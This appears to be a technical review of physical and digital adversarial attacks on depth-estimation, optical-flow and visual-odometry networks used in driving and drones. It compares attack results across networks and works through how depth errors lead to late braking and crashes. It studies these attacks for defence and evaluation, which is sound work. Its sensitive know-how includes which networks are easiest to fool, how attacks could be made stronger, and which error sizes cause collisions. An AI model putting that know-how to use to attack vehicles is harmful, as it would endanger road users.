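The table compares results from three papers. Cheng et al. and Zheng et al. report the change in a car's estimated depth in meters, while Chen et al. report it as a percentage for various targets. All results except those in the normal-paint column come from attacks on the named network itself.

| Network | Training | Printed patch (Cheng and colleagues) | Normal paint (Zheng and colleagues) | 3D2Fool texture (Zheng and colleagues) | Four generated objects (Chen and colleagues) |
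|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Self-supervised | 12.84 m | 1.25 m | 12.75 m | 59% |
| Depth Hints | Self-supervised, with extra hints from stereo matching | 10.03 m | 1.12 m | 10.31 m | 46% |
| ManyDepth | Self-supervised, multi-frame | 5.88 m | 0.82 m | 6.78 m | 43% |
| Robust-Depth | Self-supervised, with simulated bad weather | – | 0.13 m | 2.24 m | – |
| MonoDEVSNet | Supervised on synthetic images, self-supervised on real ones | – | – | – | 52% |
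| Depth Anything | Foundation | – | – | – | 29% |

Neither Cheng and colleagues' transfer test nor Chen and colleagues' paper gives each network's error against the true depth, so they don't show whether the more accurate networks were also harder to attack.

In all three papers, Monodepth2 was the easiest of the first three networks to attack and ManyDepth the hardest. The road patch by Liu, Wu and colleagues produced the same order. ManyDepth may be harder to attack because it compares several frames. A pattern on a parked car moves through the image just as the car does, so matching it between frames should give the correct distance. None of the papers tests this explanation, and it would not hold for a moving car.

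The self-supervised networks' values under 3D2Fool differ by a factor of nearly six, so self-supervision alone is a poor guide to how easily a network can be attacked. Zheng and colleagues attribute Robust-Depth's low value to its training with simulated weather. But its values are about 6 to 13 times smaller than Monodepth2's for all seven textures, including normal paint. A network that outputs all depths on a smaller scale would show much the same pattern, and the main paper doesn't explain how each network's output was converted to meters. Reporting percentage changes would have removed this doubt.

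The ranking can also depend on the details of the attack. Chen and colleagues repeated their test with three other ways of guiding the image generator. With two of these, both weaker than their own method, Depth Hints was the least affected of the five networks, changing by 11% and 7%, while Depth Anything changed by 18% and 14%. With their own method, Depth Hints changed by 46% and Depth Anything by 29%.

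### Supervised and self-supervised networks

Yamanaka and colleagues attacked one network of each kind and found the supervised one harder to fool. Both had learned from the same KITTI images and took 512 × 256 px input, but the supervised network used DenseNet-161 as its encoder, while the other used the older and simpler VGG-16. Yamanaka and colleagues suggest that the supervised network's greater complexity made it more robust, but their experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of supervision.

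The lens-scratch attack in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* allows a fairer comparison because Monodepth2 and the supervised network md4all share a backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. The table gives the average error against laser-measured distance, with and without the attack. A plus sign means the network placed the vehicle too far away.

| Network and time | Training | Error without scratches | Error when aimed closer | Error when aimed farther |
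|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, day | Self-supervised | +10% | −11% | +24% |
| Monodepth2, night | Self-supervised | −11% | −40% | −3% |
| md4all, day | Supervised | +7% | −9% | +18% |
| md4all, night | Supervised | +14% | −19% | +37% |
| DCPI-Depth, day | Self-supervised | 0% | −10% | +5% |
| DCPI-Depth, night | Self-supervised | +3% | −6% | +39% |

The scratches changed Monodepth2's estimates more than md4all's by day, whether they made the car look nearer or farther away, but they changed md4all's more at night. The error under attack would be misleading on its own, because at night Monodepth2 underestimated the car's distance by 11% before the attack, and scratches meant to make the car look farther away canceled most of that error.

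Even md4all and Monodepth2 differ in more than supervision. Md4all is designed for difficult conditions such as darkness. He and colleagues also used md4all's output as it was, but scaled Monodepth2's by a constant from KITTI's stereo cameras, although the test images came from nuScenes. For DCPI-Depth, they matched the clean estimate around each vehicle to laser measurements, which largely explains why its clean error is close to zero.

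The road-patch test by Liu, Wu and colleagues doesn't support a simple rule either. The patch affected one supervised network, DPT, more than all three self-supervised networks, and the other, GLPN, less than all three.

### Attacks transferred from another network

Cheng and colleagues optimized a patch on each of three networks, then tested every patch on all three. The values are average depth errors for the same black SUV.

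| Patch optimized on | Tested on Monodepth2 | Tested on Depth Hints | Tested on ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 12.84 m | 1.90 m | 0.30 m |
| Depth Hints | 9.04 m | 10.03 m | 0.52 m |
| ManyDepth | 4.65 m | 1.93 m | 5.88 m |

The patch made for Depth Hints was about 90% as effective on Monodepth2 as on Depth Hints, but the patch made for Monodepth2 lost 85% of its effect on Depth Hints. Transfer is therefore not a fixed measure of how similar two networks are, because it can depend on which network the patch was made for.

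The patch optimized on ManyDepth caused an error of 5.88 m on that model, about 19 times the 0.30 m caused by Monodepth2's patch. Testing with only Monodepth2's patch would therefore suggest that ManyDepth is almost immune. Query-based attacks can also understate a model's vulnerability. In the 2024 paper *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, a query-based attack caused an average error of only 0.924 m on an ordinary Monodepth2 after 5,000 queries, while attacks with access to the weights caused more than 10 m when they could change each color value by up to 0.1.

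Lens scratches transferred better than patches. At night, scratches optimized on md4all made Monodepth2 estimate vehicles as 19.1% closer. Scratches optimized on DCPI-Depth shifted md4all's estimate by −23.7%, compared with −16.3% for those optimized on Monodepth2, even though Monodepth2, unlike DCPI-Depth, shares md4all's backbone.

Some of this apparent transfer would occur with any scratch. Random scratches shifted DCPI-Depth's estimate by 6.2% at night, compared with 10.6% and 12.7% for scratches optimized on the other two depth networks. He et al. also report only the larger shift from each pair of attacks, one meant to decrease the estimated depth and one to increase it, which makes transfer look somewhat stronger. The evidence for transfer is much better on md4all, where random scratches caused a shift of only −3.3%.

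### Foundation depth models

Depth Anything had the smallest change of the five networks in Chen and colleagues' main test, but the change was still 29%, enough to make a pedestrian at 20 m appear nearly 26 m away. Liu, Wu and colleagues' road patch and Kusakabe and colleagues' projected light also worked against Depth Anything models. In each case, the attackers used the foundation model itself to optimize the attack.

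The 4% that Chen and colleagues report for a road patch on Depth Anything is weaker evidence, because they don't say whether they optimized the patch separately for each network. Liu, Wu and colleagues' patches had almost no effect on networks other than the one they were optimized on, so a value near 4% would not be surprising for a patch optimized on another network. The 4% therefore doesn't show that Depth Anything can resist a road patch optimized for it.

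It is also unclear what Chen and colleagues' comparison shows about foundation models in general. They describe all five networks as trained on KITTI, so their Depth Anything was presumably a version fine-tuned on driving images. Depth Anything is the only transformer among the five. Its lower value could come from its architecture, its large and varied training set, the fine-tuning, or an attack that suits convolutional networks better.

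Other work attacks DINOv2, which supplies Depth Anything's encoder. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested two DINOv2-based depth networks on images from NYU-Depth v2, an indoor dataset. Their root-mean-square errors were 0.49 and 0.46 m without an attack and rose significantly when the attack could change each color value by up to 8/255. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) used the same limit in a 10-step attack on DINOv2 with a linear depth layer, tested on 648 indoor images. *Dithering Defense* (2026) also tests DINOv2's robustness on indoor depth. Large-scale pretraining evidently doesn't make depth estimates immune to small perturbations, but these depth tests don't include a conventional network for comparison.

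There appears to be no published test that attacks foundation and conventional depth models equally hard while holding the other differences constant.

### How resolution and alignment affect the comparison

A network's input resolution can change the strength of an attack before the network processes the image. A patch 100 px wide in a 1242-px-wide KITTI frame shrinks to 82 px at the 1024-px input width used by Cheng and colleagues, and to 52 px at the 640-px width used by Wong and colleagues. The smaller patch loses fine detail, which may weaken the attack. A network with a low input resolution could therefore look robust for a reason unrelated to its training.

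Relative depth models add another difficulty, because evaluators usually align the models' output with the true depth before measuring the error. Suppose an image shows five equally large surfaces at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 40 m, and the network estimates these depths correctly. The evaluator rescales every depth map so that its median matches the true median of 15 m.

- An attack multiplies every depth by 1.3. The median becomes 19.5 m, the evaluator multiplies everything by 15/19.5, and the reported error is zero.
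- An attack moves only the vehicle at 10 m, to 13 m. The median is still 15 m, so the vehicle's error of 30% remains.
- An attack moves only the vehicle at 15 m, to 19.5 m. This vehicle now sets the median, so rescaling puts it back at exactly 15 m and makes the other four surfaces appear 23% too close.

In the last case, alignment hides the error on the attacked vehicle and creates errors everywhere else. A real vehicle usually fills much less of the image, so it shifts the median less, but a close vehicle or an attack on several objects can still shift it noticeably.

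Alignment that also fits an added constant can hide even more error. Many relative models output inverse depth, so a surface at 10 m has the value 0.10 and one at 50 m has 0.02. If an attack lowers every value by 0.01, the surfaces appear to be at 11.1 m and 100 m. The evaluator's fit adds the 0.01 back, so the measured error is zero even though the farther surface appears twice as far away as it is.

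The remedy is to fit the scale, and any constant, on the clean image and keep them fixed for the attacked image, as He and colleagues did for DCPI-Depth. The attack then can't affect the correction, but the clean error still depends on how much true depth the evaluator used for the fit.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A controlled experiment would train two copies of one architecture on the same driving images at the same resolution, one using measured depth and the other using view reconstruction. Stereo pairs would give the self-supervised copy a metric scale, so neither copy's predictions would need alignment. To test the effect of large-scale pretraining, the researchers would train each copy twice, once from random weights and once from Depth Anything's encoder. Training each of these four versions several times would show how much robustness varies by chance.

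The researchers would then optimize the attack from scratch on every trained network, with the same patch size, number of steps and random restarts. They would also need to try several losses, since Chen and colleagues' results show that a weak attack can reverse the ranking. They would separately report results for patches transferred from the other networks and for random patterns of the same size. For each network, the results should include the error in the target vehicle's estimated distance before and after the attack, as a percentage of its true distance.

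If the two training methods gave similar results with the same encoder, the differences in current comparisons would more likely come from architecture, data or measurement. If the pretrained versions remained harder to fool even against attacks optimized on them, that would be the first good evidence that foundation models are more robust. Depth Anything's encoder has had both general image pretraining and pretraining on depth, so the four versions would not separate the effects of the two. Adding a fifth version that starts from DINOv2 would make that possible.

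## From wrong depth and flow to distance, speed and braking

A planner rarely uses a depth map or a flow field directly. Other programs first turn them into objects with a position, size and speed. These steps can enlarge an error, hide it or turn it into a different kind of error.

### From a depth map to a detected box

The pinhole relation also works in reverse. If the pixel at column u and row v has an estimated depth Z, it corresponds to a point at

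X = (u − cx)·Z/f and Y = (v − cy)·Z/f,

where X runs sideways, Y runs downward and (cx, cy) is the pixel on the camera's axis. Applying this to every pixel gives a cloud of 3D points called pseudo-LiDAR, because it resembles the output of a laser scanner (LiDAR) and detectors built for laser data can use it. Wang, Chao and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation*, argued that earlier camera-based 3D detectors had done badly because of how they represented depth, not because the depth was poor. Weng and Kitani (2019), in *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud*, developed the same idea independently, but found that noisy depth was the bottleneck of their pipeline.

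A depth error moves a point along its line of sight, so it changes X and Y as well as Z. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is 20 m away and the focal length is 720 px, so the car spans 65 px. If the network estimates 26 m for every pixel on the car, the car appears 2.34 m wide. If the camera is 1.65 m above the road, the bottom of the car also ends up half a meter below the road surface. The car keeps its proportions, though, so a detector may well still recognize it but place it at the wrong distance.

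Weng and Kitani describe two faults that occur even without an attack. An object's points can lie behind their true position, so the detected box has the wrong center. Depth estimates are also unreliable along an object's outline, which leaves a tail of points in the background and makes the object's size hard to judge. To remove the tail, their pipeline keeps only the points inside the object's outline in the image, then adjusts the 3D box until its projection matches the object's 2D detection. Neither step would correct an attack that moves the whole car. The shifted points still lie inside the outline, and a box that is 30% larger and 30% farther away has the same projection.

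Printed patches usually move some points more than others. The main test by Cheng and colleagues shows this in its uneven depth changes. The back of the car, which should be nearly flat and upright, appears as points at many different distances.

### Vehicles lost to a pseudo-LiDAR detector

Cheng and colleagues used PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018), a detector designed for laser data. It groups the points into vertical columns, computes features for each column with a small network and runs an ordinary 2D convolutional detector on the resulting map. The back of an unpatched car fills a short row of columns. When a patch changes the depth estimates, many of the points move to columns farther back, and the pattern no longer looks like the cars in the training data. This is probably why the detector misses the car, although Cheng and colleagues showed only the distorted points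 and did not examine the detector's features.

Pseudo-LiDAR has a different density and distribution from laser data, so Cheng and colleagues trained PointPillars from scratch on point clouds that Monodepth2 had produced from KITTI images. The detector's average precision for cars was 61.04%, close to the 63.49% they cite for Apollo, Baidu's driving system. The 61.04% may be too high. *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* (2020) showed that published KITTI validation results for such detectors were substantially biased because the depth networks had been trained on some of the same images.

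In the digital test, an attack counted as successful if PointPillars detected the unpatched car but not the patched one. The detector found the unpatched car, 7 m away, in all 100 scenes. A patch covering one ninth of the car's rear hid the car from the detector in 95 scenes with Monodepth2, 93 with Depth Hints and 98 with ManyDepth. A patch covering one third of the rear succeeded in every scene with all three networks.

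A larger depth error did not always mean a higher success rate. ManyDepth had by far the smallest error, about 6 m, yet the detector missed slightly more cars with it than with the other two networks. An error of that size is evidently enough to make the detector miss a car at this distance. The detector had also been trained only on Monodepth2's point clouds, so it may handle distorted ones from another network less well.

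On the road, the same detector processed the depth maps from the drives behind the BMW.

| Route | Frames with the car detected, no patch | Frames with the car detected, patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 of 477 (98.32%) | 45 of 468 (9.62%) |
| 2 | 354 of 412 (85.92%) | 11 of 408 (2.70%) |
| 3 | 348 of 402 (86.57%) | 10 of 402 (2.49%) |
| All | 1,171 of 1,291 (90.70%) | 66 of 1,278 (5.16%) |

The fall from 90.70% to 5.16% is far too large to come from differences between two drives on the same route, but Cheng and colleagues don't say how close a box had to be to the car's true position to count as a detection. Some of the missing detections could therefore be boxes at the wrong distance, and a car detected 8 m too far away poses a different problem for a planner than a car that isn't detected at all.

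### Detectors that predict depth themselves

Many 3D detectors use no depth map and predict each vehicle's distance, along with the rest of its box, from a single image. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* tests lens scratches on three of these detectors, FCOS3D, PGD and OVM3D. The table gives the change in a vehicle's estimated distance as a percentage of its true distance. The last column gives the share of vehicles that the detector found in the clean image but missed in the scratched one.

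| Detector and time | Random scratches | Aimed closer | Aimed farther | Vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D, day | +0.20% | −2.06% | +3.39% | 8.06% |
| FCOS3D, night | +1.28% | −1.65% | +6.46% | 0.21% |
| PGD, day | +0.04% | −2.05% | +2.87% | 5.76% |
| PGD, night | +0.78% | −1.93% | +6.15% | 0.75% |
| OVM3D, day | −0.51% | −4.33% | +3.40% | 6.73% |
| OVM3D, night | −0.41% | −7.52% | +8.51% | 0.77% |

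The largest shift, 8.51%, would change the estimated distance of a car at 20 m by 1.7 m, compared with 7.2 m for the most affected depth network. He and colleagues suggest that the detectors are less affected because they use features of whole objects and have learned the usual size of cars. Scratches optimized on one detector caused another to miss some vehicles but did not produce a controlled distance error.

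The shares of lost vehicles probably understate how often scratches can make a vehicle disappear. The optimization penalized any scratch that did so, because the goal was to shift the vehicle's estimated distance. An attacker who wanted the vehicle to disappear would drop that penalty.

The effect on OVM3D was larger with real scratched covers. With the camera and the car stationary, the estimated distance changed by up to −10.7% by day and +16.9% at night, relative to a second camera behind a clean cover. When the headlights pointed straight at the camera, the detector lost the car in every frame with the scratched cover and in 6.1% of frames with the clean one. High beams blinded both cameras completely.

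### Sideways speed

A program can compute an object's sideways speed by combining depth and flow. If the object stays at distance Z and its image moves by Δu pixels in the time Δt, the object has moved sideways by Z·Δu/f, so its speed is

V = Z·Δu/(f·Δt).

For an object 20 m away, a shift of 8 px in 0.1 s with a focal length of 720 px gives a speed of 2.2 m/s. If an attack raises the estimated depth to 26 m and leaves the flow unchanged, the speed estimate rises to 2.9 m/s. Depth and flow errors multiply, so a depth 30% too large and a flow 25% too large give a speed 63% too high.

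Slow objects are the most sensitive to flow errors. A pedestrian crossing the road 20 m away at 1.4 m/s moves only 5 px between frames. An error of 3.5 px, the average effect of Schmalfuss and colleagues' universal perturbation on RAFT, would change the estimated speed by about 1 m/s, so the person could appear almost stationary.

### Erased flow and a moving camera

You et al. take a blank flow field to mean that a program will detect no moving object. This is reasonable for a fixed camera, such as the one in their tests or a surveillance camera. They name vehicle tracking and obstacle avoidance as uses of optical flow but didn't measure the effect on either.

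When the camera is in a moving car, zero flow can make a stationary object seem to move. Driving forward makes the stationary world stream outward in the image, and a program has to subtract this expected flow to detect objects that are themselves moving. Suppose the car travels at 15 m/s and a parked car is 20 m ahead, 120 px to the right of the point the camera is heading for. After 0.1 s the distance is 18.5 m and the parked car should appear at 120 × 20/18.5 = 129.7 px, so its correct flow is 9.7 px outward. If an attack reduces the estimated flow to zero, subtracting the expected flow leaves 9.7 px inward. At this distance that amounts to 0.25 m in 0.1 s, so the parked car seems to pull out into the lane at 2.5 m/s.

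Zero flow also fits an object that travels ahead at the same speed as the camera. If the attack produced zero flow on a vehicle ahead that had just started to brake, it would therefore hide a real danger instead of creating a false alarm. Both cases assume that the car knows its own speed from another source, such as its wheels. If the car computes its movement from the same flow, the attack also corrupts its estimate of the flow caused by its own movement, which it subtracts to find how other objects move.

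### Time to contact

Time to contact is the time until the camera reaches an object if the closing speed stays constant. With distance Z and closing speed C it is

τ = Z/C.

A camera can measure the time to contact, Z/C, even when the distance Z and the closing speed C are unknown. An object of height H has the image size s = f·H/Z, where f is the focal length, and this size grows at the rate f·H·C/Z². Dividing the size by its growth rate gives s/(f·H·C/Z²) = Z/C, so the unknown height cancels out.

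At 20 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to contact is 2.0 s. How a depth error affects this depends on its form:

- If the attack adds 6 m to every estimate, the distance becomes 26 m but still shrinks by 10 m/s, so the time to contact rises to 2.6 s.
- If the attack multiplies all depths by 1.3, the distance is again 26 m but seems to shrink by 13 m/s, so the time to contact stays at 2.0 s.

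The second result holds only if the program computes the closing speed from the same wrong depths. If it instead treats the object as stationary and uses the car's wheel speed as the closing speed, it divides 26 m by 10 m/s and gets 2.6 s again.

A changing error can do more harm than a constant one. In the digital tests by Cheng and colleagues, the depth error grew as the car came closer. If the true distance falls from 20 to 19 m in 0.1 s while the error grows from 6.0 to 6.2 m, the estimated distance falls from 26 to 25.2 m. This implies a closing speed of 8 m/s and a time to contact of 3.2 s, when the true time is 1.9 s.

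Flow-based estimates are sensitive in another way, because they depend on small changes in an object's width in the image. A car 1.8 m wide spans 64.8 px at 20 m and 68.2 px at 19 m, a growth of 3.4 px. An attack that moves one edge inward by 1 px reduces this growth to 2.4 px and raises the estimated time to contact from 1.9 to 2.7 s. Adding the same false motion to both edges doesn't change the estimate, because it depends only on the difference between their motions. The average flow deviation over the image is therefore a poor measure of this risk.

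### A braking calculation

A car at speed v that reacts after time t and then brakes at a constant deceleration a needs the distance

v·t + v²/(2a).

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with 0.5 s to react and a deceleration of 6 m/s², this is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m. Suppose a stationary car stands ahead, and the system starts to react when it estimates this distance. If it overestimates by 6 m, the true distance at that moment is only 20.25 m. The reaction uses up 7.5 m and leaves 12.75 m for braking, so the speed at impact is

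√(15² − 2 × 6 × 12.75) = √72 ≈ 8.5 m/s, or about 31 km/h.

This crash is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the system brakes at the last possible moment, relies on this one estimate and never brakes harder than planned. Most systems would leave a margin. Even in this example, a deceleration of 8.8 m/s², which is possible on dry asphalt, would stop the car in time, but the system would have to detect the error first.

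If a car starts braking e meters too late but still before the impact, it hits the obstacle at √(2·a·e), where a is its deceleration, regardless of its initial speed. Errors of 1, 3 and 6 m therefore give impact speeds of 3.5, 6.0 and 8.5 m/s, whether the car was traveling at 15 or 30 m/s. When the error grows with distance, the initial speed matters, because a faster car has to decide to brake much farther from the obstacle. Overestimating the distance by 30% gives an impact speed of about 8.5 m/s at an initial speed of 15 m/s, but almost 16 m/s at 30 m/s.

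The error that matters is therefore the one at the distance where braking has to start. In this example, the strongest daytime result of the lens scratches, a shift from about 20 to 26 m, falls almost exactly at that distance. The road test by Cheng and colleagues covered only distances of 7 to 10 m, where a car at 15 m/s could not stop for a stationary obstacle anyway. In normal following, both cars move at similar speeds, so the error becomes dangerous only when the car in front slows down. In the digital tests by Cheng and colleagues, the error exceeded 3 m at all distances up to 35 m, which would mean an impact at 6 m/s or more.

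An attack that makes objects look closer causes the system to react too early. If the distance estimate is 32% too short, the system reacts at 38.6 m instead of 26.25 m. Braking early for a real obstacle is mostly harmless, but braking hard for a car that is not in the way could cause a rear-end collision.

### Measured effects on driving, flight and action recognition

Zhou and colleagues tested how the attack affects braking by a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA. Without the attack, the car stopped right behind a fire truck. With the added lens, the system overestimated the distance to the vehicle ahead, braked too late and crashed. The program altered the simulator's correct depth values where the lens would be, rather than using a depth network's estimates, and passed them to prediction, planning and control. The test therefore shows what a given depth error leads to, but not whether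 a real lens would cause a large enough error. Zhou and colleagues describe only examples and give no crash rate.

A more informative test would run many routes with a real depth network and count the collisions. It could use the score from *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems in CARLA. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each kind of infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 60 out of 100.

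*Omni-IGN* (2026) shows how a drone's obstacle avoidance depends on depth, though it doesn't test attacks. It estimates depth from stereo images and feeds it to a network that predicts collisions. A safety layer changes the drone's planned movement whenever the predicted collision probability is too high. In 90 simulated flights, the mean depth error was 0.14 m and the largest was 1.13 m. The drone reached its goal 86 times, and the safety layer corrected 23.3% of its actions. The system evidently tolerated errors of about a meter, but the physical attacks on monocular depth caused errors of several meters. The flights don't show at what error the system would start to fail.

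*Obstacle Avoidance Using a Monocular Camera* (2020) describes a drone that flew using a depth network and a second network that chose its movements. Tuning the second network's training did not make collisions rare, so a third network was added to predict them. Even without an attacker, it missed 4.6% of the frames labeled as collisions. A separate predictor can catch some of the depth network's mistakes, but if it uses the same depth map, one attack can mislead both.

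For optical flow, the clearest measured effect comes from action recognition, where a program names what people in a video are doing. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a two-stream classifier, which uses both the frames and the flow between them. On UCF-101, a collection of short action videos, sparse and imperceptible changes greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, and the attack also transferred to classifiers whose weights the attacker didn't have. The attack targeted the final label, so the result doesn't show how wrong the flow has to be, and a small flow error of the right kind may be enough.

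### What can stop an error from spreading

Most driving systems track objects over time. A tracker predicts where each object should be next, so it can ignore an estimate that doesn't fit and keep following an object through a few missed detections. If the estimated distance to the car ahead jumps from 20 to 26 m within 0.1 s, the car would have to be pulling away at 60 m/s, which any tracker should reject. But a patch on a car is there from the start, so the estimate may never jump. In the road test by Cheng and colleagues, the detector found the patched car about once every 19 frames, or every 4 seconds at the frame rate they evaluated. Trackers often require several detections in a row before they accept a new object. This rule would discard most of the few correct detections, making the attack more effective.

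Other sensors can supply a distance that the attack doesn't affect. Radar measures both distance and closing speed directly. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019) uses a very sparse, cheap laser scanner to correct stereo depth, spreading a few exact measurements across the whole depth map. This improved 3D detection on KITTI. A few laser points on a patched car might correct its depth in the same way, although the method was designed for ordinary errors. He and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on how much weight the system still gives the corrupted camera.

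Combining pseudo-LiDAR with the original image helps less. An image detector may still recognize the patched car, but, as Cheng and colleagues note, it doesn't supply the missing distance. The system could estimate that distance from the point where the detected car meets the road, using the flat-road formula. A patch in the middle of the trunk would not affect this estimate unless it also fooled the image detector.

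Some planners use neither dense depth nor flow. The systems in *AD²* (Transfuser and Interfuser) are end-to-end models, which learn to drive from sensor data without a separate depth estimator. An attack optimized on Monodepth2 therefore has no separate depth estimate to corrupt in these models, though it might still disturb them by accident. An attacker who has the weights can also optimize against the driving decision directly.

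## Attacks on visual odometry

The earlier examples of sideways speed and time to contact mostly treated the car's own movement as known. Visual odometry estimates this movement from the camera's images, and drones and robots rely on it where GPS is poor, for example between tall buildings. An attack on it can distort a vehicle's estimate of its own position even if the estimated distance to every obstacle is correct.

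### From image pairs to a trajectory

*TartanVO* (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020) describes a learned system in which a flow network, PWC-Net, feeds a pose network that estimates the camera's relative pose, meaning its rotation and translation between two frames. The pose network also receives the focal length, because a longer lens produces larger flow for the same rotation. As with depth networks trained on ordinary video, the scale is undetermined, so TartanVO estimates only the direction of the translation, and the distance moved has to come from another source.

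To obtain a trajectory, a program writes each relative pose as a 4 × 4 matrix and multiplies the matrices in order:

T = T1·T2·…·Tn.

Each translation is relative to the direction in which the camera faces at that moment, so one wrong rotation also turns every later movement.

Suppose a camera moves straight ahead by 1 m per frame, and every estimate contains a false turn (yaw) of 0.05° to the left. After 100 frames the estimated heading is wrong by 5°, and the sideways drift is

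sin 0.05° + sin 0.10° + … + sin 5° ≈ 4.4 m.

After 200 frames the heading error is 10° and the drift 17.5 m, so twice the distance gives four times the drift.

Random errors accumulate more slowly because they partly cancel. If the yaw errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05°, the typical heading error after 100 frames is 0.05° × √100 = 0.5°, and the typical sideways drift is about 0.5 m. After 200 frames the drift is about 1.4 m. An attacker therefore causes more drift with small errors in one direction than with larger errors that cancel. With a focal length of 720 px, a yaw of 0.05° shifts the image by about 0.6 px.

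### A patch that stays fixed in the scene

In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) attacked TartanVO with a flat pattern on a wall. They gave the network the true length of each movement, arguing that a vehicle can estimate it from its speed. The attack could therefore change the estimated direction and rotation, but not the distance covered.

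A patch on a wall changes its position and shape in the image as the camera moves. Because the patch is flat, a homography H, which maps a plane in the scene to the image, describes this change exactly. To include the lighting, Nemcovsky and colleagues prepare every frame once with a black square in the patch's place (I0) and once with a white square (I1). The frame with patch P is then

H(P)·(I1 − I0) + I0,

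multiplied pixel by pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.1 with the black square and 0.7 with the white one, a patch value of 0.5 gives 0.4. The optimizer can't use colors that the surface could not show in that light.

The patch moves through the image just as the wall does, so a perfect flow network would estimate its motion correctly, and the camera's estimated movement would not change. PWC-Net also resisted small patches in the flow tests, but this patch is much larger, and the attack can exploit the pose network too. Nemcovsky and colleagues report no flow errors, so it is unclear which of the two networks fails.

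The attacker tries to maximize the distance between the estimated and true positions at the end of a trajectory. One version of the loss sums this distance over every stretch that begins at the starting point. With three movements, these are 1, 1–2 and 1–3. The other version also includes stretches that begin later (2, 3 and 2–3) and averages over stretches of equal length. Both versions favor errors that accumulate, because a false left turn followed by an equal false right turn adds little to the longer stretches.

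Optimization starts from random colors. In each of 100 steps of projected gradient descent, the program runs TartanVO on all training trajectories with the current patch and sums the gradients. At the end, it selects the universal patch with the highest loss on evaluation trajectories.

### Simulated flights and real footage

The simulated data consist of 100 trajectories through a city scene, each about 10 m long with 60 frames. The patch is a 30 m square on the side of a building, about 50 m from the camera, and fills 22% of the image on average. The table gives the final position error as a percentage of the distance traveled. The black-square values follow from the ratios that Nemcovsky and colleagues report.

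| Test | Black square | Separate patch for each trajectory | Universal patch, training trajectories | Universal patch, new starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, after 10 m | 26% | 103% | 80% | 61% |
| Real footage, after 1.56 m | 15% | 34% | 22% | 19% |

Because TartanVO uses the known length of each step, these percentages can be pictured as angles. A straight path that is 15° off course ends 26% of its length away from the true position. An error of 61% corresponds to about 36°, and one of 103% to about 62°.

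The black square is the unattacked baseline, so there is no result for a bare wall. White squares, random patches and scrambled versions of the universal patch produced slightly smaller errors than the black square. The effect therefore depends on how the colors are arranged. The new starting positions face the same wall in the same scene, so the 61% is not evidence that the patch would work on another street.

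The error also depended on the size of the patch. A patch that filled 10.2% of the image produced an error of 48% from new starting positions, and one that filled 7.5% produced 31%, only slightly above the baseline. Few attackers could cover a wall with a 30 m pattern, but a smaller patch closer to the camera would fill as much of the image.

For the real footage, Nemcovsky and colleagues flew a small drone 48 times toward a screen in an indoor arena, while a motion-capture system recorded its true position. A program then inserted the patch into the recorded frames. According to the supplement, printed markers on the screen showed how black and white ink would look in that light. Although the compositing was careful, the experiment did not test a printed patch. On flights from new starting positions, the universal patch increased the error from about 23 cm to about 30 cm. It filled only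 8.8% of the image, which probably explains part of the weaker effect.

In the final test, also simulated, a navigation program used TartanVO's position estimates to steer toward a target 45 m away. The best universal patch raised the position error from 63% to 71% of the distance, or from about 28 to 32 m. The error was already large without the attack, and with only ten flights, some of the increase may be due to chance. Nemcovsky and colleagues warn that a patch could put a vehicle on a collision course, but they didn't count collisions.

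### Small perturbations against pose networks

Some pose networks take two frames and output the relative pose directly, without optical flow. Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*, attacked the one in SC-Depth, a self-supervised system that trains its depth and pose networks together. They used projected gradient descent and the network's weights to change each pixel by at most ε of 255 brightness levels, and tested the attack on two KITTI drives.

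An untargeted attack, which only tried to increase the training loss, needed ε = 16 to raise the errors to 2.5–3.3 times their normal size. Targeted attacks worked with much smaller changes. The table shows how many times larger the average error per movement became at ε = 4 on the two drives.

| Goal of the attack | Translation error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse left and right turns | 4.8× and 5.8× | 18.5× and 17.8× |
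| Report backward movement | 2.2× and 2.3× | 3.7× and 3.2× |
| Reverse the whole pose | 1.5× and 3.1× | 8.4× and 7.8× |

Reversed turns quickly cause large errors in the estimated trajectory. If a car turns 90° left and the network estimates 90° right, the estimated heading is opposite to the true one, and each further 100 m of straight driving adds 200 m to the position error. Even at ε = 1, this attack added false loops to the plotted route. Chawla and colleagues show the drift only in such plots and do not report the final position error.

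Making the car appear to move backward was harder. A likely reason is that the cars in KITTI turn both ways but almost always drive forward, so the network's training data contained very little backward motion.

The attack is also less practical than a patch because it needs access to the image stream and a new perturbation for every pair of frames. Each frame belongs to two pairs, and the procedure appears to perturb it separately for each. An altered camera image would be the same in both pairs.

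Untargeted perturbations did not transfer to two other pose networks, G2S and the transformer-based MT-SfMLearner. Targeted perturbations increased these networks' drift but left the shape of the route largely intact. Images that fooled SC-Depth's pose network raised its depth network's error by at most 4%, and images that fooled the depth network affected the pose network just as little. An attacker would therefore have to optimize for both depth and movement to corrupt both estimates.

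### What limits the drift

The attacked systems in both studies chain one estimate to the next and never correct earlier ones. Practical navigation systems often have safeguards that limit the resulting drift.

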